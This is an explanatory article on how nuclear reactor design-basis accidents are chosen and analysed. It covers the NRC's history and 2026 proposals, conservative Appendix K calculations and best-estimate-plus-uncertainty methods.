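# Design basis, conservatism and best-estimate analysis in nuclear reactor safety

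## Choosing the accidents a reactor must be designed to survive

The design basis of a nuclear power plant is the set of conditions and events that its safety equipment must withstand, including pipe breaks, equipment faults, losses of electrical power, and earthquakes, floods and storms up to a stated size. The plant's designers propose the set, and a regulator reviews it (in the United States, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, or NRC). The designers must then show by calculation that the plant would withstand every event in the set. They can use deliberately pessimistic models and inputs, called conservative analysis, or realistic models with a stated uncertainty, called best estimate plus uncertainty. Both methods cover only the events in the set, so the choice of events comes first.

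### Decay heat and the barriers around the fuel

Most power reactors use ordinary water as coolant. The fuel is ceramic uranium dioxide pellets, stacked inside thin zirconium-alloy tubes, called cladding, that are about four metres long. A large reactor holds tens of thousands of these tubes, and water flowing between them carries the heat away. In a boiling-water reactor, that water turns to steam and drives the turbine. In a pressurised-water reactor, it stays liquid, at about 155 times atmospheric pressure, and boils a separate supply of water in a steam generator.

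Splitting uranium leaves radioactive fragments, nearly all of which stay in the fuel pellets. To reach the public, they would have to escape the pellet, the cladding, the steel vessel and pipes of the cooling circuit, and finally the containment, a strong building that can hold pressure. Engineers use the term defence in depth for several independent layers of protection, arranged so that the failure of one does not cause an accident. The term also covers layers of equipment and procedure, from careful operation through emergency cooling to evacuation plans.

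Control rods can stop the chain reaction in seconds. They cannot stop the heat, because the fragments go on decaying. Katharine Way and Eugene Wigner published a rough formula for this decay heat in 1948:

$P/P_0 \approx 0.0622\,[\,t^{-0.2} - (t+T)^{-0.2}\,]$

Here $P_0$ is the power before shutdown, $t$ the number of seconds since shutdown and $T$ the number of seconds the reactor had been running. For a reactor that has produced 3,000 megawatts of heat for a year, the formula gives:

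| Time after shutdown | Share of full power | Heat |
|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 6.0% | 180 MW |
| 1 hour | 1.0% | 30 MW |
| 1 day | 0.44% | 13 MW |
| 1 week | 0.24% | 7 MW |

Modern standards give somewhat higher decay heat in the first hours. Thirty megawatts boils away about 13 kilograms of water a second, or nearly 50 tonnes an hour. If nobody replaces that water, the core uncovers and the cladding heats up. The hot zirconium in the cladding reacts with steam, releasing hydrogen and more heat, and eventually the fuel melts. Much of reactor safety therefore involves keeping the core supplied with water for days after shutdown.

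### From the maximum credible accident to the design basis

In the 1950s the US Atomic Energy Commission, the NRC's predecessor, judged a proposed reactor largely by its site. The applicant described the "maximum credible accident", assumed that a large share of the core's radioactivity had escaped into the containment, and calculated the dose to people living nearby. For water reactors the accident was usually the complete break of the largest coolant pipe. The Commission wrote this method into its 1962 siting rule.

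Applicants and reviewers had no agreed way to decide which accidents were "credible", and they excluded some disasters, such as the bursting of the reactor vessel, citing good manufacture. The scheme also relied on the containment, but by the mid-1960s reactors had grown so large that reviewers no longer trusted a containment to hold in a molten core. The main task became preventing the core from melting. That depended on the emergency core cooling system, the pumps, tanks and pipes that put water back into the core after a loss of coolant.

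The NRC glossary entry *Design-basis accident* defines the term as a postulated accident that a plant must withstand without losing the systems that protect the public. This modern term no longer implies that the accident is the worst that could happen. Because the accident is postulated, a regulator can require equipment to be sized for it without predicting that it will occur.

Applicants also still carry out the older exercise, in which they assume a substantial release of radioactivity into the containment and calculate the doses. In the NRC's transcript of a July 2026 meeting, *737th Meeting Advisory Committee On Reactor Safeguards (ACRS)* (2026), Kevin Coyne of the NRC explains that the staff use this release to test the containment and its related systems, and do not look at how often it would happen.

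### The selection, step by step

An analyst starts by listing initiating events, which are faults that disturb the plant and would lead to damage if nothing responded. For large water reactors, Chapter 15 of the NRC's Standard Review Plan lists these events by physical effect: too much or too little heat leaving the core, a loss of coolant flow, a surge in power, or a gain or loss of water. Designers of gas-cooled or molten-salt reactors have no such list and must work through the plant system by system. *Technology-Inclusive Identification of Licensing Events for Commercial Nuclear Plants* is the NRC's guidance for doing this.

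The analyst then groups the events by frequency. US practice separates anticipated operational occurrences, which are expected at least once in a plant's life (such as a turbine trip or the loss of grid power), from postulated accidents, which are not expected to happen. The more frequent the event, the less damage the regulator allows. An anticipated occurrence should leave the cladding intact, while an accident may damage some fuel, provided that the core stays coolable and doses stay within limits.

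Each group contains too many variants to analyze separately, since a pipe can break at many places and to any width. The analyst therefore looks for the limiting case, the variant that comes closest to an acceptance criterion (a limit that a calculated result must not exceed), and uses it to represent the rest. The limiting case depends on the criterion. For example, the break that heats the cladding most may not be the one that raises containment pressure most.

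Under the single-failure criterion, the analyst adds the failure of one piece of safety equipment to the initiating event and the damage it causes, choosing the failure that makes the result worst. A plant with only one emergency pump cannot meet this criterion, so designers must duplicate safety equipment.

One example is the complete break of the largest coolant pipe in a four-loop pressurised-water reactor. The pipe has an inside diameter of about 0.7 metres. The analyst assumes that water pours from both broken ends, through a total opening of about 0.77 square metres. The reactor loses most of its water in roughly half a minute. This stops the chain reaction, because the water also slows the neutrons that sustain it, but the fuel still produces decay heat.

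Four pressurised tanks, one on each loop, now discharge by themselves, but the tank on the broken loop empties onto the floor. The analyst also assumes the outside grid has failed, so the pumps depend on two diesel generators, each powering one set. If the single failure disables one diesel, three of the four tanks and one of the two sets of pumps must be enough to protect the core.

Losing a diesel may not be the worst failure, because it also disables half of the sprays that cool the containment. Sprays lower the containment pressure, which makes it harder for steam to escape and let water refill the core. Losing one injection pump while every spray runs can therefore leave the fuel hotter than losing the whole diesel. An analyst who relies on intuition can pick the wrong case, and a result that improves when more equipment fails is a sign of this mistake.

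### Whether the largest break belongs on the list

No commercial water reactor has suffered a complete break of a main coolant pipe. Critics of the requirement to design for one have long argued that it distorts the plant's design. They say that diesel generators must start and take load within seconds, which wears them out in testing, and that effort goes into preparing for a break that will almost certainly never happen. Defenders reply that a plant with enough pumping capacity for the largest break has spare capacity for problems nobody foresaw.

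In 2005 the NRC proposed a compromise, the transition break size. For pressurised-water reactors this was roughly the inside diameter of the largest pipe that joins the main loop, about 14 inches in many plants. Designers would treat breaks up to that size as before. For larger breaks they would still have to show that the core stayed coolable, but they could use realistic assumptions, count on grid power and leave out the additional single failure assumed for smaller breaks. The staff withdrew the draft in 2012, after the Fukushima Daiichi accident in Japan.

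Utilities want to use more highly enriched fuel and keep it in the core longer, but pellets can crumble after long service and spill out if the cladding bursts. This has revived the idea of reclassifying the large loss-of-coolant accident as a beyond-design-basis event, one rarer or more severe than those the safety equipment was designed for. NRC staff have described the reclassification as a key proposed change in the rulemaking on such fuel.

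The Electric Power Research Institute, an industry research body, made a narrower request, asking the NRC to let plants leave the spilling of fuel, but not the break itself, out of their large-break analyses. According to the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards' *Summary Report and Certified Minutes* (2026), the supporting calculation puts the chance of a main loop pipe rupturing well below one in a million per reactor-year over 80 years of operation, with a detectable leak appearing first and giving operators ample time to act. The committee, a panel of experts whose advice to the NRC is required by law, agreed that this was an adequate basis for the request. The figure comes from a model of how cracks grow and could not have been obtained by counting broken pipes.

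### What the list left out

On 28 March 1979, the pumps feeding water to the steam generators stopped at Three Mile Island Unit 2 in Pennsylvania. The reactor shut itself down within seconds. A relief valve opened to reduce the pressure, as designed, but then stuck open. A lamp in the control room showed only that the signal to close the valve had been sent, and the operators believed it was shut. Emergency injection started automatically, but the operators saw the water level rising in the pressuriser, the tank that controls pressure in the cooling circuit. Their training had taught them to avoid overfilling it, so they throttled the injection. Water drained from the circuit for more than two hours, and about half the core melted. The containment held, and little radioactivity escaped.

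The size of this leak was well within the design basis, and the pumps could have handled it if the crew had left them running. The selection procedure required designers to consider one equipment failure, but not a crew that switched off working equipment because of misleading instrument readings. Its focus on the largest break had also drawn attention away from small ones.

Probabilistic risk assessment estimates how often chains of failures would lead to core damage or a release of radioactivity. For each initiating event, the analyst considers whether each protective system works or fails, then multiplies the event's frequency by the probabilities of the successes and failures in each resulting sequence. The 1975 Reactor Safety Study, which Norman Rasmussen led for the NRC, used this method and estimated that core melting would occur about once in 20,000 reactor-years. It found that small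 leaks and ordinary upsets contributed more to that frequency than a large pipe break did.

An example with made-up but plausible numbers shows what the method adds. Suppose that a plant loses the outside grid 0.05 times a year and has two diesels, each of which fails to start one time in 50. If the failures are independent, both diesels fail with probability 0.0004, and the plant loses all alternating-current power 2×10⁻⁵ times a year. Now suppose that one diesel failure in 20 has a cause that disables both, such as bad fuel. That adds about 0.001 to the chance of losing both, and the frequency rises to 7×10⁻⁵ a year, most of it from the shared cause. An analyst applying the single-failure criterion would have assumed that one diesel failed and the other worked, and so would have missed the shared cause.

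Engineers call this total loss of power a station blackout, and the NRC issued a separate rule to cover it in 1988. The NRC had issued another rule in 1984, after the automatic shutdown at the Salem plant in New Jersey failed twice within four days. That rule covers events in which something else goes wrong and the control rods fail to shut the reactor down. Neither event was added to the list of design-basis accidents. Plants must be able to cope with both, but the requirements are less strict than for a pipe break.

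In its 2012 design standard, the International Atomic Energy Agency named this middle ground "design extension conditions". These are accidents outside the design basis that designers must still consider, using realistic methods, and they include accidents in which the core melts. Analysts studying these conditions look especially for cliff-edge effects, in which a small change in an input makes plant conditions suddenly much worse. For example, if the batteries that power the instruments last four hours, a blackout of three hours and fifty minutes may be harmless, but one of four hours and ten minutes may leave the operators without instrument readings.

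### The frequency thresholds proposed in 2026

The US NRC's rules identify "safety-related" equipment, which must meet stricter quality standards, by its function in "design basis events", but the general definitions don't specify which events those are. In practice, everyone used the Chapter 15 list, which the agency now considers a poor fit for newer designs. In May 2025, President Trump directed the agency in Executive Order 14300 to adopt "determinate and data-backed thresholds". In July 2026, it proposed a rule, *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices*, that would define both design-basis and beyond-design-basis events.

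The numbers themselves are in a companion document, draft regulatory guide DG-1454. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards' *Proposed Rulemaking on Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices* (2026), a letter of 24 July, sets them out:

| Frequency of the initiating event, per reactor-year | Category | Analysis |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁴ or more | Design-basis event | Traditional conservative methods, to prove the safety-related equipment |
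| From 10⁻⁶ up to 10⁻⁴ | Beyond-design-basis event | Realistic conditions and best-estimate methods, with key uncertainties and cliff edges examined; ordinary equipment counts unless the event disables it |
| Below 10⁻⁶ | Not credible | None, unless another regulation requires it |

For the upper two bands, the analyst compares the threshold with the upper 95% confidence bound on the frequency rather than the central estimate. Suppose an event has a central estimate of 4×10⁻⁵ a year and an upper bound of 2×10⁻⁴. The estimate alone would put the event beyond the design basis, but the bound brings it inside, so it gets the conservative analysis. If better data later lower the bound to 8×10⁻⁵, twice the estimate, the event moves out of the design basis even though the plant has not changed.

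This seems a sensible way to allow for ignorance. When an event has never happened in N reactor-years, the 95% upper bound on its frequency is about 3/N. The world's power reactors have run for roughly 20,000 reactor-years, which gives a bound of 1.5×10⁻⁴ per reactor-year, so even an event that has never occurred at any of them would count as design basis on the operating record alone. Getting the bound below 10⁻⁶ by counting would take three million reactor-years without the event. For frequencies that low, "data-backed" has to mean data on parts and materials, fed through a model, as with the pipe ruptures above.

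Another weakness is that the classification depends on how analysts define an event. A fault with a bound of 2×10⁻⁴ falls inside the design basis, but if analysts split it into four faults, one for each cooling loop, each may have a bound near 5×10⁻⁵ and fall outside. The NRC plans to address this with guidance on how to identify, group and quantify initiating events, though the result will depend largely on how reviewers apply it.

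NRC staff told the committee in July that, besides selecting events by frequency, DG-1454 brings into the design basis any single operator action or control-system failure that could upset the plant and lead it into an undesirable state. The staff kept the frequency thresholds out of the rule so that applicants could justify different ones. Coyne expected most of the Chapter 15 list to stay the same for existing plants. The violent ejection of a control rod would probably move to a lower category, while the loss of a safety-grade electrical bus, at about 10⁻³ a year, would be added. The large pipe break would stay where it is under these definitions because the emergency-cooling rule governs it separately. Existing plants need not adopt the scheme, but the staff intend any that do to adopt all of it, including the unwelcome events.

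Separate rules still apply to blackout and failure to shut down, whatever their frequency. Committee member Robert Martin worried that an applicant might now treat failure to shut down as a "checkbox" and dismiss it by citing a risk figure. The NRC's Jacqueline Tulip replied that the proposal removes no existing requirement, but said that such an analysis might support a request for an exemption. Thomas Roberts, another member, pointed out that the shutdown rule was based on a frequency of about 10⁻⁵, ten times the new cut-off for credibility. Coyne said that the staff would consider such cases individually.

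The proposal had not become law by late October. Comments closed on 31 August. NRC's *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices* (2026), the slides for a public meeting in August, gives December 2026 as the estimated date of the final rule. On 28 October, *Rule to Streamline Licensing for Reactor Designs OK'd* (gHale, 2026) described a different measure as the first major change to reactor regulations that the agency had finalised under the order. The new definitions would govern applications filed 180 days or more after the final rule takes effect.

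In its letter, the committee supports the rulemaking in general and calls the threshold scheme viable. But it objects that the thresholds account only for how often an event is expected, not for how severe it would be, and suggests adding limits on consequences within each category. Without them, two events with the same frequency get the same treatment even if one would release far more radioactivity.

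DG-1454's definitions also conflict with a scheme already in use. Many developers of reactors that do not use water follow the Licensing Modernization Project, which the Nuclear Energy Institute, the US industry's trade association, set out in *Risk-Informed Performance-Based Technology Inclusive Guidance for Advanced Reactor Licensing Basis Development* (2019). That scheme classifies whole sequences of failures, whereas DG-1454 classifies initiating events, and the two use different cut-offs. In the diesel example, the Licensing Modernization Project would classify the blackout, at 7×10⁻⁵ a year, and DG-1454 would classify the loss of the grid, at 0.05 a year. The NRC chose initiating events because working out sequences usually takes a full risk assessment, which its older licensing rules do not require. But both schemes use the term "design basis event", and "design basis accident" would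 remain undefined in those older rules.

The most serious doubt raised by the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards concerns defence in depth. The draft guide treats compliance with the existing licensing rules as proof that a plant has enough of it. The committee accepted this for large water reactors, for which the rules were written. The special requirements on blackout and failure to shut down came from experience with those reactors and reflect their particular weaknesses. A reactor with an unfamiliar coolant and passive safety systems may have other weaknesses, and little operating history to reveal them. The committee asked the staff to specify when compliance is enough and to write guidance for separately assessing designs for which it is not.

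## Calculating an accident on deliberately pessimistic assumptions

US regulators developed conservative analysis in most detail for the large loss-of-coolant accident. The main result of this analysis is the peak cladding temperature, the highest temperature the cladding reaches anywhere in the core.

### Blowdown, refill and reflood

When the largest pipe of a pressurised-water reactor breaks, most of the water escapes in the first half-minute or so, a phase called blowdown. The fuel pellets are still much hotter than the cladding around them, and once the flow of water fails, this stored heat spreads outward and can heat the cladding by hundreds of degrees within seconds. The pressurised tanks start to discharge when the circuit's pressure falls below their own. At first, steam rushing up the gap between the core and the vessel wall can carry the tanks' water round to the broken pipe and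 out, a loss called bypass.

Refill begins as the steam flow dies down and water collects in the bottom of the vessel, with the core almost dry. A hot stretch of fuel that produces 40 kilowatts per metre at full power still produces about 1.6 kilowatts per metre half a minute after shutdown. Without cooling, the fuel heats up by roughly 15°F (8°C) a second, so a ten-second delay in refill adds about 150°F (80°C).

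In reflood, water rises into the core from below. The hot cladding boils it, and the steam and droplets cool the upper part of the core before the water gets there. But the steam must escape through the pipes and steam generators, and the resulting back-pressure slows the rising water. At one inch a second, the water takes 144 seconds to cover a 12-foot core. The cladding often reaches its peak temperature during this phase. The water then cools it suddenly, which can shatter cladding that has become brittle.

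### The five limits and the reasons for them

The US rule for this calculation is 10 CFR 50.46. The government's online text, eCFR's *Acceptance criteria for emergency core cooling systems for light-water nuclear power reactors*, sets five acceptance criteria:

1. The cladding gets no hotter than 2,200°F (1,204°C).
2. Oxidation consumes no more than 17% of the cladding's thickness at any point. If a tube bursts, the analyst must count its inner surface too.
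3. The reaction of cladding with water or steam produces no more than 1% of the hydrogen that would form if all the cladding around the fuel reacted.
4. The core keeps a shape that water can cool.
5. The emergency system keeps the core temperature low, and removes decay heat, for as long as the radioactivity requires.

The first two limits are meant to keep the tubes from shattering. Hot zirconium takes up oxygen from steam. Some of the oxygen forms a brittle layer on the surface, and some dissolves in the metal underneath, which stays tough only while it contains little oxygen. At Oak Ridge National Laboratory, D. O. Hobson oxidised rings of cladding in steam and squeezed them. The 17% limit separated tough rings from brittle ones fairly well up to about 2,200°F. Above that temperature the metal dissolves more oxygen, and rings could crack even with less oxidation. The Atomic Energy Commission's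 *Concluding Statement of Position of the Regulatory Staff* (1973) cites embrittlement experiments as the reason for lowering an earlier limit of 2,300°F to 2,200°F and adding the oxidation limit.

Temperature also matters because the reaction speeds up steeply as the metal gets hotter, and it releases heat of its own. Louis Baker and Louis Just published an equation for it in 1962:

$w^2 = 33.3\times10^{6}\;t\;e^{-45{,}500/RT}$

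Here $w$ is the zirconium consumed, in milligrams per square centimetre, $t$ is the time in seconds, $T$ is the temperature in kelvins and $R$ is the gas constant, 1.987 calories per mole per kelvin. For a tube 0.57 millimetres thick, with steam reacting with both surfaces, the equation gives 17% oxidation after about 160 seconds at 2,200°F and after more than nine minutes at 2,000°F.

### Why the Commission prescribed the assumptions

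In 1970 and 1971, engineers in Idaho tested a small model of a reactor circuit, and nearly all the emergency water they injected went out through the break. The Atomic Energy Commission issued an interim policy in 1971 and then held a public hearing on it. By April 1973 the hearing had lasted 122 days and filled more than 22,000 pages of transcript. One group of critics, the Consolidated National Intervenors, had more than 50 of those days to question other parties' witnesses. According to the Commission's staff, some witnesses from the national laboratories at first disputed parts of the staff's case, and two members of the staff's own team largely rejected its original position.

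With so few experiments, nobody could show how accurate a realistic calculation would be. The Commission instead specified many of the equations and inputs, choosing ones it expected to make the result too hot. This also gave reviewers a text to check each plant's calculation against, so that they did not have to argue the physics again every time. eCFR's *Appendix K to Part 50* contains these instructions, which date from January 1974. The main ones are:

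| Required assumption | Effect on the calculation |
|---|---|
| The reactor has been running at 102% of licensed power, with the most uneven power distribution its licence allows | More stored heat and decay heat, concentrated in the hottest rods |
| Decay heat from fission products is 1.2 times a 1971 standard for a reactor that has run indefinitely | Faster heating throughout the accident |
| The cladding reacts at the Baker-Just rate and never runs short of steam | More oxidation, hydrogen and heat |
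| Emergency water injected during the bypass period is all lost | Later refill |
| Once a spot on the cladding has lost efficient boiling, it cannot regain it during blowdown | Less stored heat leaves the fuel early |
| Only steam cools the core during refill, and during reflood if the water rises by less than one inch a second | Hotter cladding in the later phases |
| The most damaging single failure has disabled some emergency equipment | Less water |

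The first of these assumptions, 102% power, turned out to have little basis. The NRC searched the record of the 1970s hearing, found no reason for choosing 2%, and concluded that the figure was meant to cover instrument error alone. In 2000 it allowed plants to assume less than 102% power, though not less than 100%, if they could show that their instruments justified it. The Comanche Peak plant in Texas had already obtained an exemption by installing a more accurate ultrasonic flow meter. The NRC's explanation of the change starts on the same Federal Register page as its *Monitoring the Effectiveness of Maintenance at Nuclear Power Plants* (2000).

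The NRC expected a 1% change in power to change the peak cladding temperature by about 15°F, so the whole 2% allowance added about 30°F. Experiments suggested that Appendix K as a whole added hundreds of degrees. The Nuclear Energy Institute proposed that a plant with a measurement error above 2% could rely on Appendix K's other pessimistic assumptions to cover the excess. The Commission refused because it did not want plants applying Appendix K piecemeal. A plant that wanted credit for the margin in those assumptions could use the realistic method that the rule has allowed since 1988.

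### Pessimistic for one result, optimistic for another

An engineer checking whether the containment will hold assumes a high pressure inside it. That assumption would be optimistic when calculating the effect on the cladding, because steam escapes more easily when containment pressure is high. The eCFR text therefore requires the cladding calculation to use a conservatively low containment pressure, with every pressure-reducing system running. Both calculations start from the same broken pipe, but the conditions they assume could not physically occur together.

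For some inputs, nobody can tell in advance which assumption is more pessimistic. A faster leak empties the reactor sooner, but the faster flow also carries heat away. Appendix K requires the analyst to repeat the calculation with the calculated leak rate multiplied by at least three different factors between 0.6 and 1.0, and by lower ones if the hottest case lies there. The analyst must also assume that the main coolant pumps have jammed if this gives the highest temperature, and otherwise that they spin freely. An analyst who fixes such inputs by habit can miss the hottest case in a calculation meant to be conservative.

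### What stacked margins cover

An invented example shows how quickly pessimisms add up. Suppose that a realistic calculation gives a peak cladding temperature of 1,700°F, and that five independent effects could each shift it up or down. Each effect follows a normal distribution with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 50°F. The 95th percentile of a normal distribution lies 1.645 standard deviations above its mean, or about 82°F here. A conservative analyst sets all five effects at that level and adds them:

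$5 \times 1.645 \times 50 \approx 411$°F

But independent effects rarely all go wrong together. The standard deviation of their sum is 50 times the square root of five, or about 112°F, so the 95th percentile of the sum is:

$1.645 \times \sqrt{5} \times 50 \approx 184$°F

The stacked result is 2,111°F, while the true 95th percentile is 1,884°F. The real temperature would exceed the stacked result in only about one in 8,500 accidents. However, if a common cause made all five effects rise and fall together, the 95th percentile of their sum would be the full 411°F, and stacking would give the correct 95th percentile.

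"Safety margin" can mean the distance between the calculated result and its limit, or the distance between that limit and actual failure. In the example, stacking pessimistic assumptions puts the calculated temperature only 89°F below the 2,200°F limit, although the most likely temperature is 500°F below the limit.

These pessimistic assumptions protect only against errors in the five effects the analyst included. Suppose swollen tubes block the flow of steam and add 500°F, but the model leaves this out. The calculation still gives 2,111°F, but the expected temperature is 2,200°F, and half of all such accidents would exceed the limit. Or suppose the model is right but the cladding actually fails at 1,800°F. The plant would still pass, but the cladding would fail in nearly one accident in five. Making the five inputs more pessimistic might happen to compensate for either mistake, but it would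 not reveal the mistake to the analyst.

### The case against conservatism

By 1988 the NRC had much more experimental evidence, and it changed the rule to allow realistic calculations as well. It wrote in the Federal Register (1988) that the old method, Appendix K, did not accurately describe what would happen in an accident and could therefore lead to poorer emergency cooling systems and operating procedures. It also said that the method restricted some reactors unnecessarily, which made their electricity more expensive. The NRC had already told the industry to make its small-break models more realistic after the accident at Three Mile Island, where the water drained out through a stuck valve.

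One commenter objected that the change was illegal because it rested only on saving money, and that there was nothing wrong with large conservatisms. The Commission replied that safety factors exist to cover uncertainty and should shrink as research reduces it, and that the money could do more for safety elsewhere. This principle is reasonable, but the savings were much easier to see than the safety benefits, which the Commission admitted were hard to quantify.

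The Safety Case Forum's *Appropriate Conservatism in Safety Cases* (2015), a guide by representatives of nuclear operators, describes two British cases in which pessimistic assumptions caused problems. At one site, analysts overestimated the radiation from fuel on a ramp, and the operator installed an interlock to keep people out. When workers tested it by bringing fuel up the ramp, the door still opened, because the real dose rate was too low to trip the system. At another site, designers gave a tank of self-heating radioactive liquid four cooling coils, enough for the hottest liquid they expected. The tank overcooled, so operators shut down two coils. A later review found that radioactive liquid could leak into an idle coil and flow out past the shielding when operators restarted the coil.

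The Safety Case Forum also warns that pessimistic assumptions can multiply. If an analyst overstates the amount of radioactive material, the fraction released and the fraction that gets through the filters by a factor of ten each, the calculated dose is 1,000 times too high. The Forum lists symptoms of an overly conservative safety case, including far more shortfalls than at a similar or more hazardous plant and a result that the plant's own staff don't believe. One remedy it cites is to use pessimistic values for one or two inputs and average values for the rest, which should give a result close to the true 95th percentile. In the five-effect example, setting two effects at their 95th percentiles adds 164°F, fairly close to the correct 184°F.

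The guide comes from an industry that pays for the extra equipment, and it does not identify the plants. But it also includes mistakes that were too optimistic. One author knew of two fires at a facility in ten years but assumed one fire in 10,000 years because staff had taken precautions. The interlock example is persuasive because workers could measure the real dose rate, which is a check nobody can make for a large pipe break in an operating reactor.

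### Why Appendix K survived

In 1988, 17 of the 21 commenters who addressed the question wanted the NRC to let plants use Appendix K indefinitely. The Commission agreed, judging that both Appendix K and best-estimate analysis protected the public adequately. It said a large break was so improbable that the choice of method had little effect on public risk. Plants that did not need the extra operating room could avoid the cost of a new analysis. In 2000, most emergency-cooling evaluations still followed Appendix K.

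Research had shown that the Dougall-Rohsenow correlation, a formula for heat transfer from very hot cladding, could overstate the cooling. In its Federal Register notice, the Commission still let plants with approved models keep using it, because the models' overall pessimism kept calculated temperatures well above realistic ones. A plant loses this permission if later changes lower its calculated peak temperature by a net 50°F or more. Without that condition, a plant could use up the margin to raise its power while the error remained.

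A separate rule requires plants to report within 30 days any later change or newly found error that moves the calculated peak cladding temperature by more than 50°F in either direction. Smaller ones go into an annual report. The 30-day deadline also applies when the absolute values of successive changes add up to more than 50°F. For example, corrections of +40°F and −30°F change the result by only 10°F, but they count as 70°F and trigger the 30-day report.

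Several commenters wanted to report only significant errors that had made the old result too low, or those that pushed it past 2,200°F. The Commission refused because a large error in any direction raises doubts about the whole model, and two large errors that cancel would otherwise not be reported promptly. It admitted that its choice of 50°F as the threshold for a significant change, up from 20°F, was largely a matter of judgment.

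### When the limit itself came into doubt

The oxidation limit came from tests on fresh cladding. In service, cladding slowly corrodes and absorbs hydrogen. Later experiments, many of them at Argonne National Laboratory, showed that because of this hydrogen, cladding from high-burnup fuel (fuel that has produced a lot of energy per tonne of uranium) can turn brittle in an accident well before 17% oxidation. Cladding could therefore shatter even if a calculation that overstated its oxidation put it below the limit.

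In March 2014 the NRC proposed a rule that would have made the permitted oxidation depend on the cladding's hydrogen content. The staff sent a final draft to the Commission in March 2016, and the Commission returned it in April 2024. The staff had already checked each operating plant in 2011 and concluded that they were safe, and it updated the assessment every year. The NRC's *Licensing Safety Analysis for Loss-of-Coolant Accidents* (2025) says that the existing criteria, "in conjunction with the annual NRC assessments", protect the public adequately. The agency's case therefore depends on yearly checks outside the rule as well as on the 17% limit.

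Ralph Meyer, who had retired from the NRC, raised a different problem in a petition of August 2022. Crumbled fuel can spill from burst cladding. Hot cladding can balloon and burst while it is still ductile, and the temperature and oxidation limits do not prevent this. Meyer asked the NRC to replace them with limits on how many rods may burst, 1% of the core for a small break and 10% for a large one. In *Licensing Safety Analysis for Loss-of-Coolant Accidents*, a proposed rule dated March 2024 and attached to a letter, Meyer (2024) wrote that the existing limits, "as currently applied, are not effective".

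The NRC denied the petition on 28 July 2025, but it agreed that current analyses ignore spilled fuel, that some would spill in a real accident, and that the two limits do not prevent it. Its studies predicted that, at the burnups now allowed, a large break would release 1% to 3% of the fuel in the core. The agency considered this too little to threaten cooling on a large scale, though it accepted that higher burnups might. Its objections to Meyer's remedy were stronger. The petition gave no evidence that 1% and 10% were the right numbers, and a limit on bursting would not stop brittle tubes from shattering. German regulations do limit burst rods, as Meyer said, but they do so to contain radioactivity and use temperature and oxidation limits to protect cooling.

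Meyer also disputed the common belief that the temperature limit prevents a runaway reaction between cladding and steam. The NRC replied that temperature is a simple stand-in for the conditions that lead to such a reaction. The 1973 staff statement partly supports Meyer, because it attributes the 2,200°F figure to embrittlement experiments.

The NRC's formal reason for the denial was that it preferred to take a risk-based approach to emergency cooling, starting with its rulemaking on more highly enriched fuel. The agency has since merged that work into the broad licensing proposal of July 2026 and plans to decide what to do about the embrittlement rule afterwards. NRC's *Rulemaking Activities Planned* (2026), dated 2 February, still lists the embrittlement rule, with an estimated publication date of 30 November 2027. In mid-July 2026 the regulations still contained the limits of 2,200°F and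 17%.

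## Calculating an accident realistically and stating the uncertainty

Since 1988, US plants have been allowed to replace Appendix K with a realistic calculation if they quantify its uncertainty and show a "high probability" of staying within the limits, such as 2,200°F for the cladding. The rule doesn't specify that probability. The usual figure is 95%, which the NRC staff accept in *Best-Estimate Calculations of Emergency Core Cooling System Performance* (Regulatory Guide 1.157, 1989), mainly because they already used that level in other thermal calculations.

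### What a realistic calculation keeps and drops

Under the guide, each model should predict the mean of the experimental data rather than a bound on the data. If a model leaves out a phenomenon, the analyst should normally count the omission as part of the uncertainty instead of adding a pessimistic bias. The analyst also does not have to combine conditions that could not occur together, such as the uneven power of a new core and the decay heat of an old one.

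Some assumptions remain pessimistic. The analyst still assumes a single failure, considers the accident both with and without power from the outside grid, and looks for the worst break. The 95% therefore applies to an accident that these assumptions have already made worse.

If the results follow a normal distribution, the guide lets the analyst add two standard deviations to the mean. In the earlier invented example, with a mean of 1,700°F and a standard deviation of 112°F, that gives 1,924°F, compared with 2,111°F from combining the five pessimistic values. Two standard deviations above the mean cover 97.7% of a normal distribution, and the excess over 95% allows for uncertainty about the distribution's true shape.

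Between Appendix K and full realism there are intermediate choices. Dusic, D'Auria and colleagues (2010), in *IAEA SSG-2*, describe the four options in the International Atomic Energy Agency's guide to these calculations:

| Option | Computer code | Plant conditions | Safety equipment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Conservative | Pessimistic | Pessimistic | Worst single failure |
| 2. Combined | Realistic | Pessimistic | Worst single failure |
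| 3. Best estimate plus uncertainty | Realistic | Realistic, with stated uncertainties; some at their worst | Worst single failure, no outside grid |
| 4. Risk-informed | Realistic | Realistic | Availability taken from a probabilistic risk assessment |

Many countries used option 2 in 2010, while option 4 was still rare. The agency's 2019 revision, SSG-2 (Rev. 1), still has four options, but the fourth is now a realistic analysis without quantified uncertainty, which suits accidents outside the design basis.

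### From a ranking to a bound

In 1989 the NRC and its contractors demonstrated Code Scaling, Applicability and Uncertainty, a full procedure for option 3. A panel of specialists first divides the accident into phases and ranks the phenomena in each by their effect on the peak cladding temperature. Heat stored in the pellets, for example, matters greatly during blowdown and much less during reflood. The ranking determines which models need the most testing and which inputs the analyst will vary.

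A panel can rank an input too low. Pál and Makai (2005), in *Statistical considerations on safety analysis*, discuss calculations of a simple experiment with ATHLET, a German accident code. Seemingly unimportant inputs, such as the roughness of a wall or the number of droplets in a given volume, considerably changed the calculated water levels. An analyst who had fixed those inputs at their usual values would have missed this uncertainty.

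Next, the analyst compares the code's predictions with experiments. Some experiments isolate one process, such as heat transfer from a hot rod, while others reproduce a whole accident in a model of the plant. A code can predict the right cladding temperature because two errors cancel, such as too little water and too much cooling, so the guide also requires comparing other important quantities.

Most test rigs are much smaller than a reactor, so the analyst needs tests at several scales. In the early Idaho experiments, which used a very small vessel, nearly all the emergency water went out through the break. In the 1980s, engineers at Mannheim in Germany repeated this part of the accident in a full-size vessel. Steam rose mainly on the side near the break and water came down on the other side, so more water reached the bottom than engineers had expected from the small-scale tests. Under the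 NRC guide, a code that cannot handle changes of scale is unacceptable if its errors make the accident look milder.

The analyst then gives each uncertain input a distribution. If measured heat transfer in the tests ranged from 0.7 to 1.4 times the code's prediction, the analyst might multiply that prediction by a random factor from the same range. Other inputs, such as the pressure in the emergency tanks, vary within the plant's operating limits.

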